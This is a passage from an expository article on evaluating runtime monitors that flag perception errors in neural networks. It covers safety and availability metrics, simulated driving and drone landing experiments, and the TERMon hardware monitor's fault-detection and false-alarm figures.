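| Network misses a pedestrian, no alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network mistakes a tree for a street lamp, alarm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Network right on a motorway, alarm, minor collision from behind | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The monitor prevents one serious accident and causes a minor one, so the safety gain is (1 − 0.5)/5 = 0.1. The residual hazard is (1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.3, from the pedestrian it missed and the collision it caused. It stops the car needlessly twice, so the availability cost is 2/5 = 0.4. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.4, the hazard without a monitor.

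A simpler evaluation treats all errors as equally dangerous and all false alarms as equally disruptive. The monitor then catches two of three errors and raises one false alarm, which gives a safety gain of 0.4, a residual hazard of 0.2 and an availability cost of 0.2. These scores make the monitor look much better than it is. Dario and colleagues used this simpler evaluation for the runway images, so their results don't show how many landings would have gone wrong.

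### From images to accidents

Guerin and colleagues tested how much this choice matters with a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. In each run, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checks the image's contrast and flags implausible changes in the detected boxes, such as a box suddenly appearing in front of the car. An alarm stops the car. They ran the scenario 53 times, with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

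| What the evaluation counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors on single images, with few false alarms. When it was tested on a driving car, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so much because a single false alarm ended the run. Even at a false alarm rate of 6.5%, a full run of 220 frames would average about 14 false alarms.

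The exact figures depend on severe simplifications. The car stopped instantly and never started again, whereas a real one could slow down and continue, which would reduce the loss of availability. The accident rate of about 15% also comes from only eight accidents in 53 runs, of which the monitor prevented four. But the gap between the two evaluations is too large for these details alone to explain.

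A drone experiment showed a similar gap for a different reason. A network searched 420 images for safe emergency landing areas, and a monitor checked each proposed area at higher resolution. If the monitor rejected every area, the drone opened a parachute where it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured over proposed areas, but about a third when measured by where the drone would have landed. Rejecting a good landing area looks harmless in the first measure, but it is dangerous if no other safe area exists.

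Researchers outside the group that proposed the measures have since used them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses all three to test a driving monitor. However, someone has to choose the values of S and M, and a different choice can reverse a comparison between monitors. That choice is at least explicit and open to criticism, unlike the hidden assumptions in an AUROC about which errors matter.

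### Evidence from use

Simulators make such evaluations possible because researchers can replay the same situation with and without the monitor. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Stocco and colleagues used this method in simulated driving to count the failures a monitor prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily. On a real road, nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had not braked. However, simulators leave out some of the threats found on real roads.

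*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies, including 36 from "grey" literature such as company blogs and white papers. In these studies, monitoring includes tracking a system's data, accuracy, speed and fairness over time, as well as checking single inputs, so that engineers can repair or retrain the system. When correct answers aren't available, monitors track changes in the inputs or in the mix of predictions instead of measuring accuracy. This relies on the same doubtful link between unusual data and wrong outputs as OOD detection.

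Naveed and colleagues found that methods for tracking accuracy and changes in data are fairly mature, but automated monitors that users can adapt to their needs are scarce. They also found that researchers often overlook the difficulties of the people who run these systems. They cite a review of monitoring in healthcare that found little evidence or practical guidance on how to monitor.

To judge a monitor's performance in operation, an engineer would need the number of alarms per hour, the share that were justified, the delay before the system or operator reacted, and what the operator did. Few such figures seem to be public. Even the published accounts of the Cessna flights with the Boeing network don't give the number of switches to the backup. Companies that operate monitored systems may have these records, but outsiders can't use them to check whether test scores predicted performance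 in operation.

The figures also take a long time to collect. The 100 abnormal frames in the opening example might all belong to one event lasting 3.3 seconds. To measure a detection rate of 95% to within about four percentage points, a developer needs around 100 separate events. At one event every nine hours, that takes more than 900 hours of driving, or 100 million frames. Someone must then examine the frames without alarms too, to find what the monitor missed. Ferreira and colleagues recommend recording all frames and sensor values for later labelling, and repeating the evaluation regularly because conditions change.

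### A monitor in hardware

A monitor that performs well in tests may also be too slow or too large for the machine it has to run on. Ferreira and colleagues list computing power, memory, energy and execution time among the open problems, because most monitors have to run on small onboard computers. A software monitor also shares the processor with other programs, so its delay can vary.

TERMon, the monitor built by Sateesan and Dushku, avoids this by making its decision in a dedicated circuit. It monitors eight numbers:

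- **Input:** the average and the standard deviation of the input values.
- **Activations:** the average activation and the share of zeros in the first layer, and the highest activation in a later one.
- **Output:** the largest softmax probability, its lead over the second largest, and the entropy.

TERMon applies the box method of Henzinger and colleagues to these eight numbers instead of individual units. The developer uses 50,000 training images to set the ranges for each category, leaving out the most extreme values so that about 1% of normal inputs cause an alarm.

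The circuit turns these ranges into patterns of bits. Suppose the normal range of one number is 2 to 5 for cats and 4 to 8 for dogs. The circuit checks whether each new value is at least 2, at least 4, above 5 and above 8, and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. A value of 6 gives 1110. This matches the pattern for dogs, 11?0, where the question mark accepts either bit, but not the pattern for cats, 1?00. With ten categories and eight numbers, there are 160 such checks, and the circuit does them all at once. The result is always the same as checking the ranges directly.

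### What TERMon detected

Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon on a small CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 84%. To imitate memory faults, they flipped between 1 and 500 randomly chosen bits in the network's weights. They did this in three separate sequences for each of two number formats, which gave 18 damaged networks per format.

With 32-bit weights, eight of the 18 networks were practically as accurate as before the faults, and TERMon flagged about 1% of their inputs, the same as for the intact network. The other ten lost between 49.6 and 73.7 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 88.1% of their inputs on average. With 8-bit weights, five networks lost 73.8 points, and TERMon flagged every input. Unlike a checksum, which would report every changed bit, TERMon ignores harmless faults. This is useful on a satellite or remote sensor where reloading the network is difficult.

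However, all the harmful faults were catastrophic, so the results don't show whether TERMon would detect moderate damage, such as a loss of five or ten points. All five harmful 8-bit cases also contained invalid numbers, which a much simpler check could find. The 18 networks are not independent tests, because they come from three sequences and each network keeps the earlier flips in its sequence.

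TERMon did much worse on unusual inputs. It flagged 13.6% of house numbers, 16.1% of the successful adversarial images from one attack and 1.3% of those from another. It flagged 76.2% of ordinary images with severely altered contrast, because contrast directly affects the standard deviation of the input. The rate was 15.3% for fog and below 6% for most other alterations. Adding more than 200 activation values to a Mahalanobis monitor raised its detection of house numbers only from 4.9% to 5.4%. Sateesan and Dushku therefore do not claim that TERMon reliably detects single unusual or adversarial inputs.

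### Overhead and delay

The circuit occupies about 7% of the logic and 6% of the registers on a small programmable chip and uses an estimated 151 milliwatts. It produces a result in two clock cycles, or about 15 billionths of a second. That time excludes calculating the eight numbers, which the prototype still does on the ordinary processor, so the delay of the whole monitor is longer and less predictable.

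Waiting for repeated alarms adds much more delay than the circuit. TERMon reports a persistent fault when it has flagged two of the last three inputs. If it flags each input independently with probability p, the chance of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For the least detectable of the harmful faults, p is 0.665, and TERMon has at least a 99% chance of raising an alarm within twelve inputs. At 30 frames a second, twelve frames take 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 12 metres.

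For an intact network, p is 0.0103, so the chance of a false alarm is about 0.03% for each group of three inputs. At 30 frames a second, that means about 34 false alarms an hour. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags among six inputs would reduce this to one false alarm in 9.2 million inputs, or one every 85 hours. The chance of detecting the same fault within twelve inputs would fall to 93.6%. Both calculations assume that frames are independent, and the test images were unrelated photographs. Sateesan and Dushku call for tests on normal recordings in their original order before anyone chooses a rule for a real device.
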